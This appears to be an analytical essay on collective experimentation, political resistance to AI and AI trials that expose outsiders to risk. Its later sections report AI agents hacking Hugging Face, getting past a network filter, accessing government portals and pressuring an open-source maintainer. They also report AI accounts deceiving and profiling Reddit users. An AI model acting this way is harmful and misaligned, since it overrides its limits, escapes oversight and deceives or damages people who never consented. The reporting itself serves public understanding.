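In the second period she continues only if she is a winner, so her expected payoff for that period is 0.25 × 2.2 = 0.55. Her expected total over both periods is +0.35, so she tries the technology.

If the three have to decide together, the second period depends on how many of them are winners.

| Winners | Probability | Total gain if all continue | Planner | Majority |
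|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75³ = 0.422 | −3.0 | stops | stops |
| 1 | 3 × 0.25 × 0.75² = 0.422 | 2.2 − 2 = +0.2 | continues | stops |
| 2 | 3 × 0.25² × 0.75 = 0.141 | 4.4 − 1 = +3.4 | continues | continues |
| 3 | 0.25³ = 0.016 | +6.6 | continues | continues |

A planner who maximises the total continues whenever there is at least one winner. Multiplying each gain by its (unrounded) probability gives an expected total for the second period of

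0.084 + 0.478 + 0.103 = 0.666,

or 0.222 a head. After subtracting the 0.20 that each person expects to lose in the first period, the planner expects about +0.022 a head and tries the technology.

Under majority rule, the group continues only if there are two or three winners. The expected total for the second period is then 0.478 + 0.103 = 0.581, or 0.194 per person. Subtracting 0.20 leaves about −0.006. All three people are in the same position before the trial, so all three vote no.

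The two dangers account for the whole difference between the lone decider's +0.35 and this result. With a probability of 0.25 × 0.75², a voter is the only winner and the others take 2.2 away from her, which lowers her expected gain by 0.309. With a probability of 0.75 × 0.25², she is the only loser and the others make her lose another 1, which lowers it by 0.047. Subtracting both from 0.35 gives −0.006. In this example people reject the trial mostly because they might lose a benefit, and much less because they might have to put up with a harm. The margin is thin, and a majority would vote yes if winners gained 2.3 instead of 2.2.

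### Paying the losers

The planner and the majority disagree only when there is exactly one winner. The planner then continues because the winner gains 2.2 and the other two people lose only 1 each, but those two would vote to stop. Economists who say that voters try "too little" mean that they try less than would maximise the total payoff, not that the two losers have misunderstood their own interests.

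The winner can change the losers' minds by paying them. Suppose she gives each of them 1.05 out of her 2.2. Each loser is then 0.05 better off than if the trial had stopped, the winner keeps 0.10, and all three vote to continue. If they know before the first period that the winner will pay, they also vote to start. Payments among the three do not change the total, and everyone begins with the same chances, so each person now expects the planner's +0.022.

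A winner who needs only a majority can do this more cheaply, by paying one loser 1.05 and leaving the other uncompensated. Even if she gained only 1.5 from continuing, she would keep 0.45, although the three together would be 0.5 worse off. Buying just enough votes can therefore prolong a harmful trial. Requiring full compensation for every loser prevents this, because the winner can afford to pay everyone only if her gain exceeds their combined losses.

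In *Policy Experimentation, Redistribution, and Voting Rules*, Anesi and Bowen find a similar result in a more general model, where a committee bargains in every period over whether to choose a risky reform or a safe policy. The outcome is generally inefficient if members can't redistribute anything among themselves. If they can redistribute even a little, and no member has a veto, there is always an equilibrium with the best amount of experimentation. With vetoes, the committee needs to be able to redistribute more. The three-person example suggests why, since a loser with a veto will not accept compensation smaller than her loss. Anesi and Bowen prove only that a good equilibrium exists, so a real committee might still end up in a worse one.

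Strulovici mentions side payments too, but adds that several winners may each wait for another to pay, and that such payments can be impractical or unethical. If an AI system leaks someone's medical records, that person may think no sum makes up for it. People must also believe beforehand that they will be paid. A company's promise to pay whoever its trial harms is worth little if the company can later deny the harm or dispute the amount.

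A voluntary payment becomes part of accountability in Bovens's sense if a court or regulator can order it. That power makes the promise to pay believable, and in the example a believable promise turns three votes against the trial into three votes for it. Accountability clearly increases experimentation in this case.

### Politicians who experiment because they may lose power

Elections can also encourage trials. Callander and Hummel (2014), in *Preemptive Policy Experimentation*, describe an office holder who likes the current policy and would keep it if she expected to stay in power. Because she expects a successor with other aims, she tries something new to influence what the successor learns.

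In Callander and Hummel's model, nobody knows exactly what a new policy will do, and the uncertainty grows with its distance from the current one. They prove that an office holder experiments only if her disagreement with her successor is moderate. If it is small, the successor would keep the current policy anyway. If it is very large, a trial big enough to influence the successor would do the office holder more harm than good. When the disagreement is just large enough to matter, she tries a policy in the direction the successor favours, because a bad enough result will send the successor back to the policy the office holder prefers. When the disagreement is somewhat larger, she tries a policy in the opposite direction, because luck may produce an outcome that the successor finds good enough to keep.

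A mayor who is content with human caseworkers, for instance, might run a small trial of automated benefit decisions before a more enthusiastic rival takes office. The city would learn something it otherwise wouldn't have. But she would have chosen the trial for its effect on her rival, and another design might have taught the city more. In a related model, from *Policy experimentation, political competition, and heterogeneous beliefs*, parties disagree about what policies will do. The party in power distorts its policy to reduce later uncertainty and disagreement, and so avoids facing an opponent with very different views.

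Evidence from real elections is mixed. In *The Role of Electoral Incentives for Policy Innovation*, Bernecker, Boyer and Gathmann studied American governors before and after the 1996 welfare reform. Governors with strong electoral support were less likely to experiment than those with little support, which suggests that politicians in danger of losing have more reason to gamble. But governors who could not run again experimented more than those seeking re-election, as one would expect if fear of voters discourages experiments. The study could therefore be used to argue for either closer elections or term limits as a way to encourage policy experiments. It also concerns welfare rules, which governors can choose, whereas companies make most decisions about AI systems.

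### States as laboratories

A country can also divide up its experiments so that each trial exposes fewer people. In 1932 Justice Louis Brandeis of the US Supreme Court wrote that a state could "try novel social and economic experiments without risk to the rest of the country". *Political decentralization and policy experimentation* (Cai and Treisman, 2007) reports that people in the Supreme Court have since cited his remark to defend state control over matters from medical marijuana to gun-free school zones. Supporters of state AI laws can cite it in the dispute over federal preemption.

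Callander and Harstad (2012), in *Experimentation*, identify two assumptions behind the remark: that free-riding does not undermine experiments, and that states want similar enough things to learn from one another. As an example of free-riding, suppose a trial of an AI tutor would cost either of two states 3 million dollars and produce knowledge worth 2 million to each. Together they would gain 1 million, but whichever state ran the trial would lose 1 million, so each waits for the other.

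States may also respond by running trials that are less useful to their neighbours. *Experimentation in Federal Systems* (Callander and Harstad, 2015) models districts that choose both whether to experiment and which policy to try. They would all do best by trying similar policies, since each could then use the others' results. Instead they choose policies that are further apart, to discourage the others from free-riding. A state might therefore design an AI trial around its own unusual school system, even though a more ordinary design would teach other states more.

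Callander and Harstad find that a central government can help by making policies more alike after districts have experimented, which gives each district a reason to try something its neighbours could accept. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2015) quotes Callander as favouring a "clumsy central government", one that can't dictate much but can nudge states in the same direction. In *Federal Laboratories of Democracy*, Wiseman and Owen add risk aversion to the reasons states experiment less than the "laboratories" metaphor suggests.

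Brandeis's condition that the rest of the country bear no risk is harder to meet with AI than with school rules. A state can confine a trial of AI tutors to its own classrooms, but it can't contain the effects of a model that anyone can download. An AI agent that it deploys on the internet may also do damage in another state.

### Votes in the laboratory

Freer, Martinelli and Wang (2020), in *Collective experimentation*, tested a simplified version of Strulovici's model with 96 students at George Mason University. The students played 15 rounds in groups of three, with changing partners. Each student had a 50 percent chance of being a "high type", for whom a risky project paid 500 tokens. It paid everyone else 50, and a safe project paid everyone 350. If a group started the risky project, each high type had a 50 percent chance of receiving a public signal that revealed her type. In half the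 groups, the students then voted on whether to continue. If they chose to continue, high types without a signal had another chance of receiving one, and a final vote decided between the projects.

The theory predicts that the group will give up if exactly one student receives a signal in the first stage. The other two fear that one of them will join her and impose the risky project on the third. A planner would always continue to the second set of signals, since learning cost nothing and the group could still choose the safe project at the end. Freer and colleagues therefore gave the remaining groups a rule with no vote between the two sets of signals, which ought to be better.

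Groups with one early winner gave up 33 percent of the time and groups with no early winner gave up 41 percent of the time, a difference that was not significant. The theory predicts that groups with one early winner always give up and that groups with none never do. So majorities did abandon trials too soon, but the pattern doesn't suggest that they did so because they feared a future majority.

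The rule without a middle vote also turned out worse. It led groups to adopt the risky project more often when that was efficient (94 percent of the time, against 75 percent under repeated voting), but also when it was inefficient. Compared with always choosing the safe project, groups lost an average of about 14 tokens a round under this rule and 3 under repeated voting. In the last five rounds, groups that voted repeatedly gained about 8 tokens, while the others still lost about 1. Many students voted for the risky project although no signal had told them they would benefit, and the extra vote gave the group a chance to drop it before the mistake became final.

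The students earned between $10 and $40 and had no parties, campaigns or lasting interests, so the exact rates are weak evidence about real politics. Still, the experiment gives a reason to be wary of removing votes on the basis of a theory that voters are too cautious. People can also stop exploring too soon without voting. In an experiment described in the Purdue University dissertation *Essays on Experimental Economics and Innovation*, people who explored alone commonly gave up earlier than theory predicted, apparently in part because they disliked risk.

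### Trials that nobody votes on

Companies start most AI trials, and the people affected don't vote on them. The three-person example shows what can happen then. Suppose one of the three is a company that decides for everyone and cares only about its own result. It expects +0.35, like the person who decides for herself, and goes ahead. Each of the others expects −0.20 in the first period. In the second period the company continues only if it has gained, which happens a quarter of the time, so each of the others expects a further 0.25 × −0.20 = −0.05. Over both periods the total is

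0.35 − 0.25 − 0.25 = −0.15.

With the same technology and odds, majority rule prevents a trial that would slightly raise the total net benefit, while a company that answers to nobody runs a trial in a way that lowers it. Strulovici's result is therefore a weak argument for freeing companies from political control. He compares a majority with a planner who counts everyone's gains and losses, whereas a company has little reason to count losses it doesn't bear.

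His model fits better where people vote, as on a city's plan to use AI in its schools or on the local ballot measures about data centres that Gage counted. Nearly all of those measures went against the industry, and fear of the loser trap may partly explain why. A town can't easily get rid of a data centre once it is built. But residents may also have judged correctly that they would pay more for electricity and gain little. In that case they had nothing to learn from a trial and were right to refuse it. The model also assumes that voters can stop at any moment without cost, and Strulovici says that irreversible decisions need further study.

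Winners who gain political influence make the trap worse. Strulovici points out that if higher payoffs bring more lobbying power, winners may impose a reform that harms the group, and that voters who foresee this will be more reluctant to let the reform begin. The Technology Policy Institute's *Why Policy Experiments Never End* similarly argues that government programmes acquire defenders before anyone has evidence that they work. By spending tens of millions of dollars on elections, AI companies may therefore give voters a reason to refuse trials they would accept if they were confident they could stop them later.

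Even without a vote, a company that must pay for the losses it causes will no longer run trials that are profitable only because other people bear the harm. But it may also give up worthwhile trials. In the example, the company would expect to pay each of the other two 0.75 for the first period alone, or 1.50 in total, while the most it can expect to gain is 0.35. The planner would start the trial, but the company would not, because it pays for the others' losses and receives no share of their gains. The problem is smaller for a company that can charge the people who benefit, or that can begin with a trial small enough for it to afford the losses.

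## Whether politics has slowed AI in practice

A county board can refuse permission for a data centre, and a regulator can keep a finished product off the market, but developers in the United States don't need any public body's approval for a training run. This is much of the reason that opponents have stopped some data centres and delayed some products while AI systems have kept improving at about the same pace.

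### Data centres that opponents blocked or delayed

Most news reports on local opposition draw on Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security consultancy 10a Labs. It counted about 45 projects worth $68 billion for April to June 2026, according to Uko (2026), *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects*. That was about half its $130 billion total for the previous quarter. Data Center Watch sells its full reports, and its free summary for the first quarter, *Q1 2026* (2026), doesn't define "blocked" or "delayed". Journalists use different words. Uko's headline uses "blocked" for the $68 billion, while the press mentions in Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* include a Bloomberg headline with "disrupted" and a Los Angeles Times headline with "on hold".

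Cancellations are easier to define. Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct, counted 16 American projects that developers or officials stopped between July and September 2026 because of community opposition, up from seven in the same months of 2025, according to *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026). *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) puts the planned investment halted in that quarter at about $64 billion. *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (Gutierrez, 2026) describes how Relae identifies cancelled projects and includes case studies from Arizona, Georgia, Indiana and elsewhere. The research service Heatmap Pro found a similar rise, from two cancellations in 2023 to six in 2024 and at least 25 in 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026).

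The data center projects cancelled in 2025 would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts of power, far less than developers are now building. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026) used monthly satellite images of American sites to record when foundations and steel went up. It found that developers had started 38 gigawatts of capacity in the latest twelve months, twice as much as in the previous twelve, and that 58 gigawatts were under construction.

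Cleanview did find a slowdown. Developers started 8.4 gigawatts of capacity between July and September 2026, down 28 percent from a record 11.7 gigawatts in the spring. The number of new buildings fell from 96 to 65, while their average size hardly changed. But the quarter was still the third-biggest on record, and in October developers started another 4.6 gigawatts, including 1.6 gigawatts in three very large buildings. If those three had been started a month earlier, the third-quarter fall would have been about 14 percent, so a single quarter's figure is weak evidence of a trend.

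Opposition is also only one reason data centres run late. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) cites a February report in which the data firm Sightline Climate warned that up to half of the projects due to open worldwide that year could face delays. The report listed power constraints and shortages of grid equipment alongside community opposition. The research firm SemiAnalysis disputes that half of American capacity is late, but agrees that some large projects are, including one for the software company Oracle that ran into a permitting impasse. Customers are still interested, and TechRadar's *AI data centers are taking over new capacity* (2026) reports that they leased a record 18 gigawatts worldwide in the third quarter.

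In Northeastern University's *Economist Snapshot*, Professor Aldrich argues that developers who meet organised resistance relocate instead of giving up. If he is right, the total value of cancelled projects overstates the loss to AI, because some of that investment moves to another county. Relocating still takes time, and it becomes harder as more places refuse.

### State pauses and local votes

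In Texas, political causes can be hard to separate from technical ones. On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre seeking to connect to the state's grid (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). The grid operator, ERCOT, paused its first group study of large users the same day and stopped approving power connections for data centres of 75 megawatts or more. Abbott was running for re-election, and people from both parties were protesting against projects across the state. But ERCOT also had a real engineering problem. Walton (2026), in *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*, describes a queue more than five times the highest demand the Texas grid has ever met.

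Much of that queue was speculative. When ERCOT sorted the requests in September, it put projects totalling 66.4 gigawatts in its top tier and excluded 302.2 gigawatts from the study, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. The chair of the state's utility commission had said in June that a lot of the requested load would never come to Texas. Counting all 474 gigawatts as delayed by politics would include a lot of projects that nobody was going to build.

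On 21 September Abbott also paused environmental permits. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that officials ended that pause in mid-November and that some permits were granted while it was in force. The pause on grid connections appears to have continued. National Law Review found no public notice lifting it by 28 November, and ERCOT's audit reports were not due until 10 December. Work that already had approval continued. One of the three large buildings that developers started in October is in Abilene, Texas. TechRadar lists Austin, Dallas–Fort Worth and West Texas among the world's five busiest leasing markets in the quarter when the pause began.

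New York's pause has a clearer political origin. In May 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul ruled out a moratorium because she didn't want to be inhospitable to a growing industry. In July she imposed one for a year, and then made it a centrepiece of her re-election campaign (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause*). Hochul said 30 pending applications had helped convince her. The order covers new data centres that need more than 50 megawatts, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026). Maine's legislature approved a statewide moratorium earlier in the year, but the governor vetoed it.

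Some local governments have imposed moratoriums on data centers before any developer arrived. Data Center Watch's September briefing describes a six-month moratorium in Harpersville, Alabama, which had received no proposal, and one in Independence County, Arkansas, that runs through 2031. These moratoriums may well have deterred developers, though nobody knows how many would otherwise have applied.

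Voters added more restrictions in November. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, agrees with Gage that all but one of 41 local measures went against the industry. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters declined to require public hearings on large industrial projects. Other counts are slightly higher. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* gives 45, and WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* gives 47, with two results still open. The measures ranged from outright bans to limits on energy use and requirements for public approval.

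About half of them were in Ohio. According to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026), projects with permits or already under construction will probably go ahead largely as planned, so the votes mainly affect later ones. In Piqua, voters banned data centres and removed three city commissioners who had approved one for Meta. The recall is the kind of consequence Bovens had in mind, imposed on the officials rather than the company. Other officials are likely to notice, and the research on blame suggests that some will refuse the next proposal whatever its merits.

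### Robotaxis at the city limits

Releasing an AI product is harder to block, because a company can put a chatbot online without a town's permission. But robotaxis (self-driving taxis) need public roads, which gives officials power over them. As a result, one company has faced very different rules in different places.

Waymo was already carrying paying passengers in driverless cars in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and other cities when New York City gave it a first testing permit in August 2025. The permit allowed up to eight cars in parts of Manhattan and Brooklyn, each with a trained specialist behind the wheel. In January 2026 Governor Hochul proposed letting companies run limited commercial services elsewhere in the state. She withdrew the plan in February because it lacked support in the legislature.

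Waymo also mapped Boston's streets with human drivers in 2025. City councillors held a hearing that July, where representatives of taxi and delivery drivers objected. Some councillors proposed requiring a human safety operator in every autonomous vehicle. In Washington, D.C., Waymo announced a service for 2026 while the law still required a human driver.

Part of the difference is who decides. State agencies issue the permits in California, and a 2017 law in Texas prevents cities from regulating autonomous vehicles, so local opponents in either state have had few ways to stop a service. In New York and Boston, drivers' groups could appeal to legislators or councillors who had a say. The comparison is imperfect, since Boston also has snow and an awkward street plan, and a company might have left it until later anyway. But the New York proposal is one of the better-documented cases of political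 delay in AI, because a governor proposed a specific permission and withdrew it for lack of votes.

Even here, the delay is a poor measure of how much learning was lost. Waymo kept collecting experience in other cities and can use much of it in New York, though it can't learn in Phoenix how its cars behave in a Manhattan snowstorm. Whether New Yorkers lost or gained by waiting also depends on how often the cars crash.

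### Products withheld from Europe

Companies have released several AI products later in the European Union than elsewhere. Google released its chatbot Bard in the EU in July 2023, about two months later than in most of the world, because the Irish data protection authority had asked for more information. Apple introduced Apple Intelligence on iPhones in the United States in October 2024 and in Europe about five months later, and blamed the delay on the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. Meta postponed its assistant in Europe after a request from the Irish authority, and did not license some models that handle both images and text to companies based in the EU.

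These delays came mostly from data protection and competition law, not from the EU's AI Act. The companies also chose to delay in response to those rules, and withholding a popular product puts pressure on the people who wrote them. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, took Apple's explanation as an admission that its features would restrict competition. A delayed European release is evidence that rules affect schedules, but it doesn't prove the company couldn't have complied sooner.

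Italy is a clearer test, because a regulator's order interrupted a product that people were already using. At the end of March 2023, the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, citing a recent data leak, the lack of a legal basis for collecting training data and the absence of age checks. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it four weeks later, after adding an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data.

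David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied the first days of the ban in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). They collected the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries who used GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They compared the change in Italians' output after the ban with the change elsewhere, a method called difference-in-differences. This isolates the ban's effect if output would otherwise have changed in the same way in all the countries. Italians' output fell by around 50 percent in the first two business days and then recovered. Searches for tools that bypass internet blocks rose, which suggests that many programmers spent those two days getting around the ban.

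Kreitmeir and Raschky later enlarged the sample to more than 36,000 users and found mixed effects. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), they report that less experienced programmers in Italy produced more and better code for a short time after the ban, while experienced programmers became less productive at routine tasks. Both papers measure the ban's effects on users of a finished product over a few days, not whether OpenAI learned more slowly. The company may have learned something useful about age checks that it would otherwise have left for later.

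Phone apps provide evidence of a longer-lasting effect. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel, covers 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. After the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018, about a third of available apps left the store, and the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters.

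The fall in new apps matters more to the argument about experiments. Developers can't tell beforehand which apps will succeed, so a law that discourages half of them also discourages some that would have become popular. Using a model of the market, Janssen and colleagues estimated that the law reduced both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run. Their estimate leaves out any value people place on better privacy. It also relies mainly on comparing the periods before and after the law, because the law applies to any app with European users and so left few unaffected apps to compare against. Still, this is the strongest evidence that a rule that began in politics can reduce the number of experiments. It may apply less to AI, because most of the apps had nothing to do with AI and large AI developers can afford lawyers that a two-person app company can't.

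### Training and the pauses of 2026

The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many tests of AI systems into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score was about 126 for OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023, 142 for o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It rose about 9 points a year between GPT-4 and o1, and about 16 a year between GPT-5 and Astra. In a September 2026 data insight, Epoch puts the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year. The index showed no slowdown in progress at the frontier during a period of lawsuits, local bans and heavy campaign spending.

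However, the index would miss a short interruption. At 16 points a year, a two-week halt to all progress would leave the best score 0.6 points lower than it would otherwise have been, which is not much more than the 0.4-point difference between two editions of Epoch's own figure for o1. Developers also finish most of a model's training before they release it, so the scores up to September 2026 could hardly reflect the pauses of that August and September.

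OpenAI slowed down first. On 7 August it said it couldn't rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the "critical" level of capability defined in its own safety rules (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, 2026). It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. On 18 August it announced that it had also paused some reinforcement learning (training in which a model receives rewards for good results) for two weeks. That pause followed the July test in which its models gained access to Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. The July incident and the company's own rules are enough to explain these decisions.

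Anthropic's pause also followed an incident. In July it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. It said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Its formal rules are a less likely cause, because Semafor had reported in February, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company no longer promised to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate.

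OpenAI stopped again in September, halting training, testing and other use of its most capable models wherever they had access to software tools. Accounts of the cause differ. The Press Trust of India, drawing on OpenAI's report, traced the pause to 20 September, when an AI agent in training got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. In both accounts the pause followed an incident, but safety is harder to separate from politics in the Associated Press's version because the government has an obvious interest in attacks on its own websites.

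None of these pauses followed a government order. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach in September, after the August pause had ended. President Trump was pressing the other way, promising on 29 September never to "stifle" AI. But Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, had begun its investigation before OpenAI disclosed the breach. The companies may therefore have feared having to answer for another failure, which could have made a pause more attractive. The public evidence comes mostly from the companies, which have a reason to present a pause as a free and responsible choice. It suggests that incidents were the main cause but doesn't rule out political pressure as a lesser one.

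Political opposition could still slow training by limiting the supply of data centres. These take years to plan and build, and Cleanview says that one opening today reflects a decision made about two years ago. If the opposition of 2026 leaves developers short of computing power, the effect should begin to appear around 2028, so a high score in September 2026 can't rule it out.

### The fight over who makes the rules

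Federal politicians have argued mostly about whether states may regulate AI at all. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. But in December President Trump signed an executive order that threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws his administration considered "onerous". An executive order can't repeal a state law, so developers still had to obey the existing laws without knowing whether they would last.

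In Broadband Breakfast's *Midterms Could Change the Politics of AI* (2026), Blair Levin, a former Federal Communications Commission official, explained why Congress has not settled whether to override state AI laws. He expected House Democrats to reject any bill that broadly overrode them, and Trump to reject any bill that left them in place. Joel Thayer, who heads a technology policy group, said that opponents now label even narrow proposals a gift to big technology companies before anyone has discussed what they would do. Another panellist, Evan Swarztrauber, thought that a law overriding only state rules on safety testing might still pass.

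States have continued to legislate on AI despite the stalemate. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) counts more than 1,000 AI-related bills in the last two state legislative sessions and fears that one state's law could become a national rule in practice. The number of bills is a poor measure of the burden on companies, since many never pass and others concern matters such as government use of chatbots. It does suggest how much legislation a company might feel obliged to monitor, and small companies have fewer people to do that.

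Both sides spent heavily on the midterms. Gage's figure of $72.3 million covers AI-focused super PACs. Campaigns spent over $380 million on television advertisements that mentioned data centres, according to figures from the tracking firm AdImpact in KSL's *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections*. Democrats outspent Republicans on the subject by more than three to one. The $72.3 million and $380 million overlap to an unknown extent, and an advertisement that mentions data centres may be mainly about electricity bills.

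Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November and took governorships from Republicans in Texas, Ohio, Georgia, Nevada and Iowa. How much AI contributed is unclear. In an NBC exit poll cited by Engadget, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. In an October New York Times/Siena poll cited by the Cato Institute, less than 1 percent named them the most important issue. Both results can be accurate, because a voter who cares most about the cost of living may also blame data centres for part of it.

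Politicians have reacted to the issue, whether or not it decided the election. David Crowley, the incoming governor of Wisconsin, at first opposed any moratorium but backed one during the campaign under pressure from his Republican opponent. Levin had predicted that a win for the Ohio Democrat Sherrod Brown and a defeat for Abbott would convince other politicians that the revolt against data centres was real. Brown won and Abbott lost. Nine states, with 41 percent of planned American capacity, now have a governor or governor-elect who has promised or imposed a pause, according to Cleanview's *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers*.

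That percentage is an upper limit on what the pledges might delay, and the actual share is probably lower. The percentage includes projects that developers would have dropped anyway. More than half of the capacity is in Texas. The new governor there, Gina Hinojosa, wants to stop approvals until legislators pass new laws, but Republicans still control the state Senate. In Ohio, Amy Acton supports a moratorium only until developers meet conditions such as paying all their own utility costs. Most of the candidates promised pauses while they wrote new rules, not permanent bans. The industry has begun to respond. In the week of the election, OpenAI published commitments to the communities where it builds and asked legislators for clear rules.

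### Measuring a slowdown without a comparison

Measuring how much politics has slowed AI requires knowing how fast it would have developed without the dispute. Nobody can observe how AI would have developed in the United States if no one had objected to data centres. Researchers usually compare places with more and less conflict instead, as Kreitmeir and Raschky did with Italy and its neighbours, but this works badly if projects can move from one place to another.

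Comparing a state that pauses data centre construction with its neighbour can overstate the slowdown, because projects may move across the border. Suppose Ohio and West Virginia would each have started 1 gigawatt of data centres in a year, but Ohio imposes a pause and half a gigawatt moves to West Virginia. Ohio then starts 0.5 gigawatts and West Virginia 1.5. The comparison shows a shortfall of 1 gigawatt, although the two states together still start 2. National totals avoid this mistake, but they also reflect interest rates, chip supplies and everything else that affects the whole country.

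Developers may also act early because they expect a restriction. October 2026, the last month before the election, was the second-biggest month on record for construction starts. Nobody has shown that developers rushed to start before new governors took office, but if some did, politics sped up construction in October and will appear to slow it more sharply afterwards. Comparing starts in the nine states with starts elsewhere over a couple of years, using Cleanview's monthly record, could help test this.

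Even a reliable estimate of the delay would not measure how much learning was lost. An AI company that has to wait six months for a building may run smaller experiments in the meantime, and may learn more from them than it would have by running the same method on more chips. It may also lose its best chance to find a fault early. The effect on learning depends on which trials the company postponed and what it did instead, and the counts of blocked projects include neither.

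Diversion of attention is the least measured effect. The Texas audit is an example of what a study could examine. La Nación reports that by early November ERCOT had received answers from 93 percent of 465 projects about their likely effects on local communities. People at more than 430 projects had to prepare those answers, and ERCOT's staff had to read them. Nobody has published how many hours this took or whether engineers or lawyers did the work. Nor has anyone compared that effort with how useful the answers were to a grid operator trying to work out which data centres were real.

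## Risks imposed on people who did not consent

A slower pace of AI experiments is a loss only if developers had a right to run the missing ones. Critics who doubt that they had this right argue in four steps:

1. Trials of powerful AI systems expose outsiders to harm.
2. Anyone who exposes people to a risk without their consent needs a justification that those people could accept.
3. A developer who answers to nobody can't supply one.
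4. Such trials therefore wrong the people they expose, even when no harm follows.

The complaint that AI companies experiment on the public became prominent in November 2026. On the 6th the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to create modern AI, told an audience in Berlin that everyone had become a guinea pig in an experiment run by about a dozen people, according to Radar Digital's *Yoshua Bengio warns of global experiment with AI* (2026). He said that aircraft makers and drug companies have to demonstrate safety to independent evaluators, while AI companies do much of the evaluating themselves. Three days later The New Republic published an article titled *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. On the 16th California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he argues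 that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from AI companies' "unsafe experiments".

A paying customer, a company whose servers an AI agent breaks into and a person who has never used AI have quite different claims against a developer. Whether any of these claims is good depends first on what the trials did.

### Four trials that reached outsiders

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested whether AI could change people's minds on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where members post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The researchers did not tell members about the test. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed the 1,532 comments that the researchers' AI accounts posted. For some of these, a language model first used the member's old posts to infer their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political views.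 The system drafted sixteen replies to each post, and a model picked the best. In 43 percent of the comments the account claimed a personal identity. Some accounts posed as therapists or rape survivors, according to Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies*.

The members lost no money, but they could not choose whether to argue with a machine, and strangers profiled them without asking. The researchers told the forum's moderators on 17 March 2025, after the study had ended, and the moderators told the members on 26 April. Reddit banned the accounts, and the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. Some of the anger may have come from the general dislike of experiments that Meyer and colleagues measured, but the researchers had also deceived people. Even under rules that let a review board waive consent for low-risk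 studies, researchers should inform participants afterwards where appropriate.

The researchers argued that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rule against AI comments, and that the test would be realistic only if members didn't know about it. The moderators replied that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a copy of the forum's old discussions, without experimenting on anyone. That is a good reply, although old discussions can't show how someone reacts to a live opponent. The harm to any one member was probably small.

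In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. According to OpenAI's account, summarised in Privacy International's *When AI agents act outside their remit*, the agents ran code on dozens of servers, gained full control of one, reached a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for company systems. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face reported the attack, days later.

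Agents accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026, but the Australian government didn't learn of it until 10 September, twelve weeks later. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that California accuses OpenAI's models of taking non-public data from Australian government websites that month. Access to the portal doesn't necessarily mean that an agent read anyone's medical records, but until officials knew about it, they could neither check for damage nor warn patients.

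In another case, agents that a British government institute was evaluating pressured the maintainer of an open-source software project, who had no part in the evaluation. Maintainers decide which changes go into software that other people rely on. Many are unpaid, and pressure takes up their time and may lead them to accept a bad change. People whom an agent contacts directly notice the contact at once but may not know that it is part of a test. Human researchers have treated maintainers similarly. In 2021, as Sen and colleagues recount, a University of Minnesota team studied how maintainers of the Linux operating system reviewed code by sending them deliberately flawed changes without telling them. Testers can endanger outsiders even when they are accountable, as the British institute is to ministers and the Minnesota team is to a university.

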